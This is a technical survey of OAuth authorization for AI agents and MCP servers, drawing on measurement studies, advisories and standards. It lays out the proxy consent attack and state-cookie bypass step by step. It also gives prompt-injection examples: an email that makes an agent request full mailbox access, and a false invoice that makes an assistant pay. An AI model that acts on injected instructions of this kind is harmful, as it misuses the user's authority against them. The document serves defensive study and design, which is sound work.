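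Xu then asked six frontier models to choose among minimal grants. The models picked the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the grants' names, and 79.9% of the time when Xu added the number of operations each grant permitted.

Another test mixed minimal grants with larger ones across 285 Graph tasks. In 1,708 decisions, the models chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but the one with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. Xu also compared the grants by how many operations changed something, how many services they reached and whether they included administrative functions. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was no larger than the chosen grant on any of the four measures and smaller on at least one. A benchmark that checks only whether a grant is minimal would miss nearly all of these poor choices.

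The models chose scopes from a prepared list, but an agent that writes its own request could also ask for too little or name a scope that does not exist. An MCP client that follows the specification takes its scopes from the server's response, so the provider often chooses them.

In Xu's 23,448 synthetic Google workflows of two to eight methods, choosing the narrowest minimal grant at each step led to the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. If Google is typical, step-up authorization adds little unneeded authority within one task. The larger risk is that the agent keeps those scopes when it starts the next task.

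A provider can remove some ties by adding an intermediate scope. Xu considers this practical for 41.3–66.9% of competing pairs and recommends showing the alternatives for the rest to whoever approves the grant. That gives the approver more to read.

### What Microsoft 365 applications request

Microsoft 365 shows what developers request when a provider offers many scopes. For *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) collected over 8,000 applications from Microsoft's stores, from automated installations in a test account and from a university with more than 35,000 users. They could obtain both a usable description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Together, these applications requested more than 300 distinct permissions, and each requested between 1 and 32.

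Longo and colleagues sorted the applications by description into 24 topics, such as file management and e-learning. Within each topic, they used three anomaly-detection algorithms to find applications with unusual permissions. All three algorithms flagged the same 139 applications, or 13%.

Several of these applications had far more access than their descriptions seemed to justify. The project-management application monday.com requested permission to change how every user in an organisation signs in. Officely, which books desks, could delete messages from any chat in the organisation. Sometimes an application needed the operation but not such broad access. Mindomo, for example, saves mind maps as files, but its permission covered every file in the organisation.

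Unusual permissions are not always excessive. The algorithms flagged Brochesia, a support tool, because it limited its access to individual teams, which few applications do. They can also miss excessive permissions that are common within a topic, because an application looks normal if its peers request the same ones.

Longo and colleagues therefore used a language model to compare permissions with descriptions, and it judged permissions risky more often for the most anomalous applications. They do not treat its labels as ground truth. They also inspected eight flagged applications by hand and report that the permissions of six appeared excessive or hard to justify. In their notes on the individual cases, however, they describe clear excess in only four and call the permissions of two others appropriate or well aligned with their purpose. They did not observe what any application did with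 its access, and most of the 1,069 applications were not AI agents. The study shows that developers request broad permissions even on a platform with hundreds to choose from, but the 13% is not a reliable estimate of how many developers do this.

### Whether users read what they approve

Narrower scopes can make users more willing to grant access. In a survey of 100 people by Li and colleagues, participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse fine-grained requests than conventional OAuth ones. But the survey showed participants the requests and asked them to decide, so it does not show how many people would read a consent page while trying to complete a task.

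Research on similar messages suggests that many users would not read permission prompts. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cites a study of a fitness-tracking app that found users rarely read privacy notices behind links. Another study used brain imaging to measure how responses to security warnings weaken with repetition. The effect can carry over between services. People who recognised a warning from a trusted website were less likely to read a similar one elsewhere. Attention recovers after a break from the warnings, so providers have reason to keep prompts rare.

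Agents may produce many permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. A more useful figure would be how often users approve requests that an attacker caused.

Step-up authorization lets attackers trigger requests for wider access. Zhu and colleagues describe an email that invites the user to a film night and also tells the agent to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which then requires full access to the mailbox. A user who only wanted to send a reply might notice the difference and refuse. But the consent page comes from the real provider when the user expects the agent to need some access, and a user who clicks out of habit would grant it.

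Grouping methods into scopes reduces the number of prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, with a language model playing the user. Approving by scope in MiniScope required about a quarter as many confirmations as approving every method separately. Across several simulated types of user, 18% to 60% of requests still led to a prompt. No real users took part, so the simulation doesn't measure how well people would answer the prompts. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least privilege should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

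A narrow first grant protects even users who never read the consent page, because the provider enforces its limits on every call, whereas a later step-up request protects users only if they read it and refuse it when it does not fit the task. This favours a first grant that covers routine reading, with separate scopes and prompts for deleting, sending or paying. Splitting routine reading across many prompts would interrupt users more often for less protection, and could leave them less attentive when an agent asks to delete something.

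An organisation can also take the decision away from individual users. In mid-2025, Microsoft changed its baseline security settings so that an administrator must approve new third-party applications, according to Longo and colleagues. The administrator may have little information to base that approval on. When the researchers compared three ways of installing the same Wikipedia application, only the Teams store gave any information about the permissions the application would request.

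## Confused-deputy attacks and the ban on token passthrough

Scopes limit what a token permits, but they do not establish whose request the program holding the token is carrying out. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a similar gap destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded how people used the programming language in a SYSX file called STAT, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in that directory.

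The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked only that the compiler could write in SYSX, so it let the compiler overwrite the records.

The compiler had two authorities, the user's permissions and its own. Its programmers meant it to use the user's permissions for debugging output and its own for statistics, but it had no way to specify which applied when it opened a file. Hardy saw no good way to fix this by checking file names, because some users could legitimately write to SYSX and the compiler would need a new rule for every sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy concluded that programs should use capabilities, references that both identify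 a file and grant access to it. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. Overwriting the BILL file meets these conditions, but so does writing statistics to STAT, which the compiler was supposed to do even though ordinary users could not change that file. Hardy explains the problem more narrowly, as the compiler using its own authority where it should have used the user's.

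### How an MCP server becomes a deputy

Many providers had an API long before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) existed. The storage provider's MCP server at `files.example.com` might only translate tool calls into requests to an older API at `api.example.com`. Such a server, called an MCP proxy, is a resource server to the assistant, whose tokens it checks, and an OAuth client to the older API, which requires separate tokens.

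Providers often choose this design because their existing authorization servers cannot register unknown clients. The security company Obsidian Security tested 660 authorization server endpoints and found that only 27 supported dynamic client registration (*When MCP Meets OAuth*). The proxy fills the gap by acting as an authorization server for MCP clients. Its operator registers it once with the provider's real authorization server, which gives it one fixed client identifier for all users and agents.

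Connecting an agent then involves two OAuth flows, one inside the other:

1. The assistant registers with the proxy and opens the user's browser at the proxy's authorization page.
2. The proxy sends the browser on to the provider's authorization server with its own fixed client identifier. It adds a new `state` value, which it will use to find the assistant's redirect address again.
3. The user approves, and the provider returns an authorization code to the proxy.
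4. The proxy exchanges that code for an upstream token, which it keeps.
5. The proxy sends an authorization code of its own to the assistant, which exchanges it for an MCP token.

From then on, the assistant sends its MCP token with each tool call, and the proxy uses the upstream token to call the API. The provider's authorization server has only the proxy's identifier, so it cannot tell one agent from another.

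### The proxy consent attack

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guide describes an attack on this design. The attack requires a proxy that uses a fixed client identifier upstream, allows open client registration, and does not itself ask the user to consent to each client. It also requires an upstream authorization server that stores consent in a cookie.

1. The user connects the assistant through the proxy and approves. The provider's authorization server sets a cookie in the user's browser that records consent for the proxy's client identifier.
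2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives `https://attacker.example` as its redirect address.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
4. The user clicks the link. The provider's authorization server receives the same client identifier as before, finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The provider returns a code to the proxy, which obtains an upstream token and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's address.
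6. The attacker exchanges that code for an MCP token and can now use the storage API as the user.

The user consented once, but to the assistant, not to the attacker's client. PKCE does not help, because the attacker started the request and so has the one-time secret. Binding the token to one server does not help either, because the attacker wants a token for this proxy.

Although dynamic registration is deprecated, the attack still works on proxies that support it. Client ID metadata documents would not prevent the attack by themselves, because an attacker can publish one too. A proxy that accepts them still needs to ask the user to approve each client.

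### Matching the defences to the steps

The guide requires several protections at the proxy, and Obsidian Security adds a restriction on registration.

| Defence at the proxy | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Accept only trusted redirect addresses at registration | The attacker registering `attacker.example` (step 2) |
| Ask for consent to each client before contacting the provider | A link leading straight to the skipped consent page (steps 3 and 4) |
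| Match redirect addresses exactly | The attacker using an approved client's identifier with a different address |
| Tie the `state` value to the browser that gave consent | The attacker approving in the user's place and receiving the code (step 5) |

The proxy MUST keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the browser to the provider. If the user has not approved the client, the proxy shows its own consent page, which MUST include the client's name, the upstream scopes it requests and its redirect address. Obsidian Security found servers whose consent pages omitted the name or address, leaving the user with little reason to refuse. The page must also block other websites from displaying it inside a frame, where an attacker could trick the user into clicking "Approve".

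Exact redirect matching protects the list of approved clients, because an attacker cannot impersonate a listed client by using its identifier. It does not stop the attack as described, because the attacker registered the redirect address used in that attack.

The proxy needs a protected `state` value because an attacker can otherwise bypass its consent page. The attacker starts the flow in their own browser and approves their own client at the proxy. The proxy then redirects the browser to the provider's authorization server, but the attacker copies that address instead of following it and sends it to the user. When the user opens the link, their browser goes straight to the provider without visiting the proxy's consent page. The provider finds its consent cookie in the user's browser and returns a code to the proxy, which then sends its own code to the attacker.

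Obsidian Security carried out this attack on the MCP server of Square, a payments company. After the test victim clicked once, the researchers could call Square's API with the victim's permissions, which could include access to transaction history and bank account details. Square first responded by restricting redirect addresses at registration, but attackers could still use clients registered earlier. Obsidian Security reported flaws in several companies' servers in July and August 2025, and says the companies fixed them in late September.

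To block this attack, the proxy sets a cookie in a person's browser when they approve access, and links the cookie to the `state` value. When the provider redirects a browser back to the proxy, the proxy MUST reject the request unless the cookie and the `state` value match. Only the attacker's browser has the cookie, so the proxy rejects the request from the user's browser and issues no code. The proxy MUST NOT set the cookie before approval, because a user who merely opened an attacker's link would then have it. Each `state` value MUST work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes.

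The check fails if another website can replace the cookie. Obsidian Security showed this with the website builder Wix, whose proxy cookie did not identify a user. An attacker who controlled any subdomain of `wix.com` could put their own cookie into a victim's browser, and the values would match. The researchers simulated a subdomain on their own machine rather than taking over a real one. The guide therefore requires the `__Host-` prefix on consent cookies, so that browsers accept them only from the exact host they belong to.

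Even maintainers who know about these attacks can miss part of the defence. FastMCP, a software library for building MCP servers, was the subject of a confused-deputy advisory in October 2025 (GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx*, 2025) and another in March 2026. The second, GitHub's *GHSA-RWW4-4W9C-7733* (2026), describes a FastMCP proxy that asked for consent but did not check that the returning browser was the one used to give it. Version 3.2.0 fixed that flaw. In May, the security company Aikido (2026) reported that versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.4 could, in some configurations, silently reuse a remembered approval when another website sent the browser to the proxy.

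The provider could prevent the attack by showing its consent page every time. The GitHub advisory does not treat skipping the page as a vulnerability, because many providers legitimately skip it for clients the user has already approved. The provider cannot detect that the client behind the proxy has changed, so the proxy has to check.

### What token passthrough breaks

A developer could use token passthrough to avoid the second OAuth flow. The assistant obtains a token for the storage API and sends it to the proxy, which copies it into its own request. The proxy then doesn't have to store upstream tokens, but the provider loses several of its controls.

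The most direct effect of token passthrough is the loss of audience checks. If the proxy accepts tokens that name another service as their audience, someone who steals a token from that service can use it through the proxy. The upstream API may also be built on the assumption that the proxy has already checked the token.

An agent with a token that the API accepts can also call the API directly, avoiding the proxy's rate limits and request checks. In one case reported by Obsidian Security, which does not name the provider, the MCP token contained the user's name and access key, so an attacker who obtained the token could bypass the MCP server.

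Token passthrough makes audit records less reliable at both the proxy and the API. The proxy may be unable to identify which agent sent a request, because it may not be able to read a token that another server issued. The API's logs may show the request as coming from a source other than the proxy that forwarded it. After an incident, investigators may not be able to tell from either set of records which program caused which action.

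MCP bans token passthrough by forbidding a proxy to accept a token issued for another service or to forward the client's token to an API. If the proxy and the API both check audiences, each rejects a token issued only for the other. The ban on forwarding still matters when a token is issued for both services, or when the API does not check the audience.

Token passthrough appears to be uncommon in published code. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) estimates that about 0.54% of 14,353 scanned MCP servers use it, after correcting for the scanner's errors.

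### A separate authorization for the upstream token

The current MCP specification allows a server to call an upstream API with a separate token from the upstream authorization server. One way to get this token is to have the user authorize the proxy directly. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) describes how a server can ask for this during a tool call:

1. The assistant calls a tool that needs the storage API, and the proxy has no upstream token for this user.
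2. The proxy records which user made the call and returns a web address for the user to open.
3. The assistant's software displays the address's host name and asks the user before opening it.
4. The proxy checks that the person who opened the page is the user who made the call, then sends the browser to the storage provider.
5. The user approves, and the proxy stores the resulting token under that user's identity.
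6. The assistant repeats the tool call.

The identity check in the fourth step prevents another link attack. Without it, an attacker could start the process from their own account and send the link to a victim. If the victim approved, the proxy would store access to the victim's files under the attacker's account.

The upstream token MUST NOT pass through the MCP client, so a prompt injection cannot make the assistant reveal it, although it can still make the assistant call the proxy's tools. The July 2026 revision kept this method but changed its messages. According to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers no longer send a separate notice when the user has finished.

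### Token exchange

The proxy can also trade the assistant's token for a different one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define token exchange, in which a resource server sends a token it has received to the authorization server and asks for a new one to use at another service. Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow serves the same purpose. The proxy's request could look like this, with line breaks added and the tokens replaced by descriptions:

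```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Authorization: Basic [the proxy's own credentials]

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=[the assistant's token]
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=[a token that identifies the proxy]
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&resource=https://api.example.com
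&scope=files:read
```

The subject token represents the user, and the actor token represents the program that will act for the user. The authorization server checks both, applies its policy for the storage API and may return a narrower token than the proxy already holds. The fields inside a token are called claims, and the exchange could change them as follows:

| Claim | Before: token the assistant sends to the proxy | After: token the proxy sends to the API |
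|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | `user@example.com` | `user@example.com` |
| Actor (`act`) | None; `client_id` names the assistant | `https://files.example.com`, with the assistant nested inside as an earlier actor |
| Audience (`aud`) | `https://files.example.com` | `https://api.example.com` |
| Scope (`scope`) | `files:read files:write` | `files:read` |

The subject stays the same because the proxy still works for the same user. The audience changes so that the API can accept the token and the proxy's own MCP endpoint should reject it. The actor claim lets the API record that the proxy made the request on the user's behalf, which Jones and colleagues call delegation. An authorization server can also omit the actor claim, in which case the API cannot distinguish the proxy from the user. They call this impersonation.

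Nested actor claims can record the original chain of authorization in token exchange, but the authorization server decides whether to include them. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity system for agents, therefore overstates its objection that token exchange leaves no record of the chain. Under the token exchange standard, the API MUST base its access decisions only on the token's main claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. It can log that a particular assistant started the request, but it cannot use the nested claim to refuse that assistant.

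Services may also record actors in different ways. In an early draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards provide the parts needed to represent a delegated actor but no consistent way to do so across token types. A provider that wants to treat agents differently therefore needs an agreement with its authorization server about what each claim means.

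Token exchange needs no browser or new consent page, so it suits a proxy that handles many calls. But the authorization server must accept the assistant's token. This is easy if the same server issues tokens for both the proxy and the API, and harder if a different company runs the API, because the two companies must first arrange for one to trust the other's tokens.

The authorization server should also require the proxy to prove its identity. Otherwise, anyone who steals the assistant's token could exchange it for others. A `may_act` claim in the original token can name the party that may act for the user, so the server can refuse an exchange by anyone else.

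Exchanging a token does not link the old one to the new one. If the user disconnects the assistant and the authorization server revokes its token, the proxy's upstream token may keep working until it expires. Short lifetimes limit how long it works, and one of the standard's examples uses a token that lasts 60 seconds.

### What the proxy can still do

A proxy that follows all these rules still has to be trustworthy. If it stores upstream tokens, someone who breaks into it may gain access to many users' accounts. The Model Context Protocol requires tokens to be stored securely. A proxy that works while users are away may also hold their refresh tokens, which makes a break-in more damaging.

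The proxy must also choose the right user's token for every call. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines servers that authorize once, save the result for the whole server and reuse it without checking who is calling. Under the MCP guidance, servers should store such data under a user identity taken from the verified token. They should not rely on identifiers that the client supplies, such as a workflow number, because another caller might guess or steal one.

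This is close to Hardy's problem. A proxy with stored tokens has the authority of all its users, and its own code selects which authority to use. With token exchange, the proxy must present the current caller's token to get upstream access, so a coding error is less likely to give one user another user's files. A compromised proxy could still exchange every token it receives while that token is valid, and make requests that no user asked for. *Proof-of-Continuity* makes the general point that possessing a token does not by itself tie its use to the request that led to it.

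The upstream provider can do little to compensate. It can restrict the scopes available to the proxy, but if all agents share one client identifier, revoking that identifier disconnects them all. Obsidian Security expects metadata documents to let more providers build MCP support into their own services and avoid the proxy's double set of tokens. The provider's authorization server could then identify each client and ask the user about it directly.

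### A deputy misled by text

The proxy consent attack does not require a language model. The proxy is ordinary software that fails to check a client, an address or a browser against an earlier record, and its developer can add the missing check.

A prompt-injected agent also meets the four conditions for a confused deputy. The sender of a false invoice cannot pay from the user's account, but the assistant can, and the email causes the assistant to pay. However, developers cannot add a check that separates the email's instructions from the user's, which is why David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, calls language models inherently confusable.

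The protections against the proxy attack do not stop the false payment, because the user approved the real assistant, the authorization code went to the right address, and the token's audience is the bank. David C advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

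## How deployed MCP servers implement OAuth

A server's operator can leave out any of the checks described so far, and an outsider can often detect the omission. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues looked for such omissions in public MCP servers for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). They searched FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index machines reachable from the internet, for traces of MCP such as the `mcp-session-id` header, and found 28,715 addresses. They then sent each address the message that opens an MCP session, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

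| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who finds a server that requires no authentication can call its tools. A static key blocks callers who don't have it, but provides no standard step for a user to sign in and consent.

Zhou and colleagues checked a random selection of servers in the first group, though they don't report how many. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the group is less alarming than its size suggests. One exception was a company's customer database, which its owner had meant for internal use. It let any visitor search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

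### How the choice of host affects access

Whether a server requires a login may depend more on its host than on its developer. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) uses data from June 2025 and describes an attempt to reach 179 servers listed in two public directories, Smithery and the official MCP registry. Smithery also hosts servers and puts a single OAuth login in front of all of them. Of the 56 servers that Sohail reached there, 53 required a login and three failed during the connection. The official registry led to 20 servers on other hosts, of which ten required a login and seven let anyone list their tools.

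The sample is small, and careful developers may prefer a host like Smithery, so the host's default may not explain the whole gap. Some hosts have the opposite default. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) lists Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces among the platforms that give a server a public address without requiring a login, so a server deployed there is open unless its developer adds access control.

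Sohail's data also suggest that the larger survey may be biased. Of the 76 servers reached, 65 answered from Cloudflare's network, which relays traffic for other companies' sites. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that FOFA and Shodan may miss servers behind such networks. If those servers require a login more often than others, 40.55% is too high for public MCP servers as a whole.

### From 7,973 servers to 119

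Zhou and colleagues tested the OAuth flow itself on far fewer servers. They had to register a test client with each server, which would have taken too long by hand, so they kept only the 1,118 OAuth servers whose metadata advertised dynamic client registration. They then excluded most of those from the tests.

| Reason for removal | Servers |
|---|---|
| Duplicate, such as another copy of the same service | 387 |
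| Company access controls kept the testers out | 316 |
| The connection or the test run failed | 207 |
| The advertised registration endpoint did not work | 50 |
| The server did not in fact require a login | 32 |
| The server returned a response without involving the user | 7 |
| **Remaining** | **119** |

The first count of 7,973 probably also includes many copies of the same services, because Zhou and colleagues had removed repeats from the original list only by network address and port.

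The 119 tested servers make up 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey. They are not a random sample, because the researchers selected only servers that offer dynamic registration. The researchers did not test any of the 316 servers behind company access controls, which may well have had stricter settings.

The researchers connected Copilot in VS Code to each remaining server, recorded the traffic and sent altered requests, for example with the code challenge removed. Their software raised 379 alerts, and they rejected 54 after checking by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone else's data, so a confirmed flaw means that a check was missing or weak, not necessarily that someone completed an attack.

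### Nine flaws

All 119 servers had at least one flaw.

| Flaw | What the server does | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registration | Lets anyone register a client with any redirect address | 114 | 95.8% |
| PKCE downgrade | Accepts a request with no code challenge, or with an unhashed one | 81 | 68.1% |
| Missing redirect display | Omits the redirect address from the consent page | 72 | 60.5% |
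| Open redirect | Accepts a redirect address that the client did not register | 28 | 23.5% |
| Blind client trust | Accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Layer inconsistency | Requires PKCE from the MCP client but omits it when calling the upstream service | 12 | 10.1% |
| Nested context pollution | Trusts a redirect address that an attacker has edited inside the `state` value | 7 | 5.9% |
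| Code replay | Accepts an authorization code a second time | 6 | 5.0% |
| Weak state | Works with a missing or predictable `state` value | 3 | 2.5% |

Zhou and colleagues report 325 confirmed flaws in total, but their counts for the individual flaws add up to 335. Their reports to vendors led to nine CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for security vulnerabilities. Seven are for open registration, one is for an open redirect combined with a PKCE downgrade, and one is for the customer database that had no login.

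### What an attacker would still need

The most common flaw is close to what dynamic registration was designed to allow, since a client that runs on a website needs a redirect address on that website. The flaw exposes users to consent phishing. For example, one of the servers gives coding tools access to error reports from a company's software, and a victim who approved an attacker's client would have given the attacker the same access. The provider could accept only the addresses of clients it knows, but then new clients could no longer connect on their own.

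A consent page that omits the redirect address makes this deception easier, because the victim cannot see where the code will go. The 60.5% of servers that omit it violate the current MCP specification, which requires the page to show the address's host name.

The PKCE figure also needs care because a server's failure to require a code challenge matters mainly when an attacker writes or alters the request. An MCP client that follows the specification always sends a challenge. Zhou and colleagues describe a document service that accepted a request with an attacker's redirect address and no challenge. They say the missing challenge made the stolen code usable, but the attacker wrote the link and could have included a challenge made from their own secret, so requiring PKCE would not have stopped the attack. Exact matching of redirect addresses would have stopped it.

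Some of the rarer flaws are more dangerous because the victim sees nothing unfamiliar. With an open redirect, the attacker can use the identifier of a client the victim already trusts, so the consent page shows that client's name. Fifteen servers accepted a redirect to a completely different domain, while the other 13 with this flaw accepted only smaller changes, such as a nonexistent path.

Nested context pollution affects servers that pass users to an upstream service, as 81 of the 119 do. Forty of those 81 store routing details, such as the client's redirect address, inside the `state` value they send upstream. An attacker can decode that value, insert their own address and send the victim the resulting link. On one database-management server, the victim would approve the request at the genuine upstream service, and the MCP server would then forward the authorization code to the attacker.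 A server can prevent this by keeping the address in its own records and sending only a random reference to it.

None of the nine tests checks whether a server rejects a token issued for another service, so the survey cannot show how many servers follow the audience rule. Much of MCP's protection against stolen tokens depends on that rule. The survey also did not examine which scopes the servers offer.

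### Ordinary OAuth providers in 2022

OAuth was often poorly implemented before MCP existed. *OAuch* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2022) ran up to 113 checks from the OAuth standards on 100 providers, 75 of them among the 10,000 most popular websites. The average provider failed 20% of the mandatory checks, and 97 had no countermeasure against at least one known threat. The most popular sites did about as badly as the rest.

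| | 100 OAuth providers, 2022 | 119 MCP servers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fully enforce PKCE | All | 68.1% |
| Do not match redirect addresses strictly | 47% | 23.5% |
| Accept a used authorization code | 14% | 5.0% |
| Offer dynamic registration | None | All, because the study selected for it |

The two studies used different tests, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, the MCP servers do not look worse than ordinary providers on these older checks, and may be better. The claim that every MCP server tested had a flaw seems less remarkable given the 2022 results.

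MCP relies more heavily on PKCE than the providers in 2022 did, because an MCP client on a user's computer cannot reliably keep a secret. All but one of those providers dealt with clients that could keep a secret, and most required it before exchanging a code for a token.

Philippaerts and colleagues also showed an attack in which weak PKCE matters. Of the 21 providers that supported PKCE, nine ignored the client's PKCE secret if the original request had contained no challenge. An attacker could start a login to their own account without a challenge, then make the victim's browser deliver the resulting code to the victim's client. The client would redeem the code and connect to the attacker's account. The invoice assistant, for example, might then save the user's documents in the attacker's storage. Three of the nine providers had fixed the fault by the time of the test, and the attack worked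 on the other six. It worked only if the client did not check the `state` value, and MCP clients should check it.

Most of the providers did not know which protections they lacked. Some assumed that their OAuth library handled security. Others left security to the clients or did not want to break existing applications. MCP's rules also changed quickly, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers implemented only enough of the OAuth flow for clients to connect.

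### Authorization reused for another caller

A server can handle the login correctly and still act for the wrong person afterwards. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* calls this caller identity confusion. In one example, a Slack connector signs in once, when it starts, with a powerful Slack token. Anyone who can reach the connector can then read and post messages, and their requests look valid to Slack.

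The study examined the source code of 6,137 MCP server projects. Its software traces each path from a tool call to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for a check on the current caller. If the code doesn't make clear whether that check exists, the software makes the call and records whether it succeeds. The study classified 2,846 projects (46.4%) as insecure.

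That percentage covers more than reused authorization. Across its categories, the study found a total of 1,279 projects with no authorization check and 1,639 with partial checks or checks that relied on information held in memory. Only 242 projects, about 4%, clearly saved one authorization and used it for every later call, which is the clearest form of caller identity confusion. Some projects fell into more than one group, and some of those with partial checks may have the same problem.

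Source code also does not show how people run a program. If a server runs on one person's computer and cannot be reached over the network, its owner is the only caller. The risk of treating another caller as the owner arises when someone makes the same program available to several people. Popularity did not indicate security, since the study judged 48% of the least popular projects secure but only 35% of the small group with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub.

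### Asana's exposure of customer data

Asana, a project-management software company, had an isolation failure on an MCP server it ran itself. It launched the server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug could let MCP users see other organisations' data. It took the server offline from 5 to 17 June, as Jessica Lyons reported in The Register. According to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025), the data included task details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers.

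UpGuard (2025) reports that no outside attack caused the Asana incident and that the MCP user's permissions limited what the bug could expose. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes a month of leaks. Asana more cautiously told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed" information, which leaves open whether anyone saw it.

Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error, so it is unclear whether the server reused one caller's authorization for another. Anyone who saw the data would have been another customer using the MCP server, so a stricter login would not have kept them out. OAuth lets a server identify whose token it has received, but the server's own code must keep each customer's records separate.

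### Whether servers have improved

In July 2026, Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, including code repositories and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 servers. Of the 414 he tested in depth, 91.8% did not use OAuth. In Zhou and colleagues' earlier survey, the comparable share was about 70%, counting both open servers and those with static keys, but the difference between the two surveys does not show a trend.

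The difference probably comes from the samples. Padilla tested without credentials, which is easier on servers that have no login. The set of available servers also changes quickly. Of 464 servers he confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, so two surveys months apart may have few servers in common.

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 came too late to affect Zhou and colleagues' results, and Padilla collected his during that same month. The revision deprecates dynamic registration, the feature behind the most common flaw. This gives providers a reason to switch the feature off but does not yet require them to.

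## Access policy set by identity providers

The checks described so far belong to the tool provider. When the user is an employee, the employer can add its own check at its identity provider, the service staff use to sign in to their work accounts. The identity provider can then refuse the agent a token even if the user would have approved the request.

Microsoft Entra is an identity provider that also acts as the authorization server for Microsoft 365 and other services a company registers with it. Administrators write its rules for issuing tokens, which Microsoft calls Conditional Access, as if-then statements. One rule might require employees to complete multifactor authentication before an agent can read their email, and another might block any agent that Entra rates as high-risk. Entra checks the rules whenever it issues or refreshes an access token.

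Microsoft warns that unless an administrator writes a Conditional Access rule for agents, every token request from an agent is "allowed by default". The agent still needs permissions to do anything with the token. Writing such rules requires a Microsoft Agent 365 licence. Microsoft's documentation has listed the licence as a current requirement since August 2026, according to EntraDiff's *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026), part of a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's pages.

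### Three ways an agent can appear

Suppose the user's company keeps its mail in Microsoft 365 and sets up the invoice assistant in Entra. According to Compass Security, which tested the system, an agent identity is created from a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials. The agent identity holds the permissions and does the work. One blueprint can have many agent identities, and an agent identity may also have a user account with its own mailbox and calendar.

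Entra issues each token to one identity, called the token's subject. A rule written for one kind of subject does not affect the others, so the administrator has to know which kind the assistant will use.

| | Agent acts for a user | Agent uses its own identity | Agent uses its own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the token | The signed-in user | The agent identity | The agent's user account |
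| Rules that apply | Rules for users and groups | Rules for agent identities or blueprints | Rules for agents' user accounts |
| Conditions available | User risk, sign-in risk, the user's network and others | Agent risk | Agent risk, device, network, where the agent runs |
| Responses available | Allow, limit or block access, or ask the user for more verification | Block | Block, or allow only from an approved device or network |

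### An agent acting for a user

Microsoft describes this as the most common pattern. It uses the on-behalf-of flow, Entra's form of token exchange:

1. The employee signs in to the assistant's application, which receives a token whose audience is the assistant's blueprint.
2. The blueprint authenticates to Entra and obtains an exchange token tied to one agent identity.
3. The agent identity presents both tokens to Entra and asks for access to the employee's mailbox.
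4. Entra validates the two tokens, applies Conditional Access and issues a new token for the mailbox.

According to Microsoft, the new token keeps the employee as its subject and identifies the blueprint as the party acting for them. Conditional Access does not apply to the second step, but the exchange token alone does not give access to Microsoft Graph.

When an agent acts on an employee's behalf, Entra applies the access rules that cover the employee. These rules can take account of an unusual sign-in or require multifactor authentication. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, network rules in this case are based on where the employee signs in, not where the agent runs.

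Rules about an agent's own risk do not apply when the agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records that Microsoft has since stated explicitly that selecting an agent identity in a rule does not cover on-behalf-of traffic. A rule that blocks every high-risk agent in the company can therefore still let one read a signed-in user's mail. To stop this, the administrator can disable the agent or prevent employees from signing in to its application.

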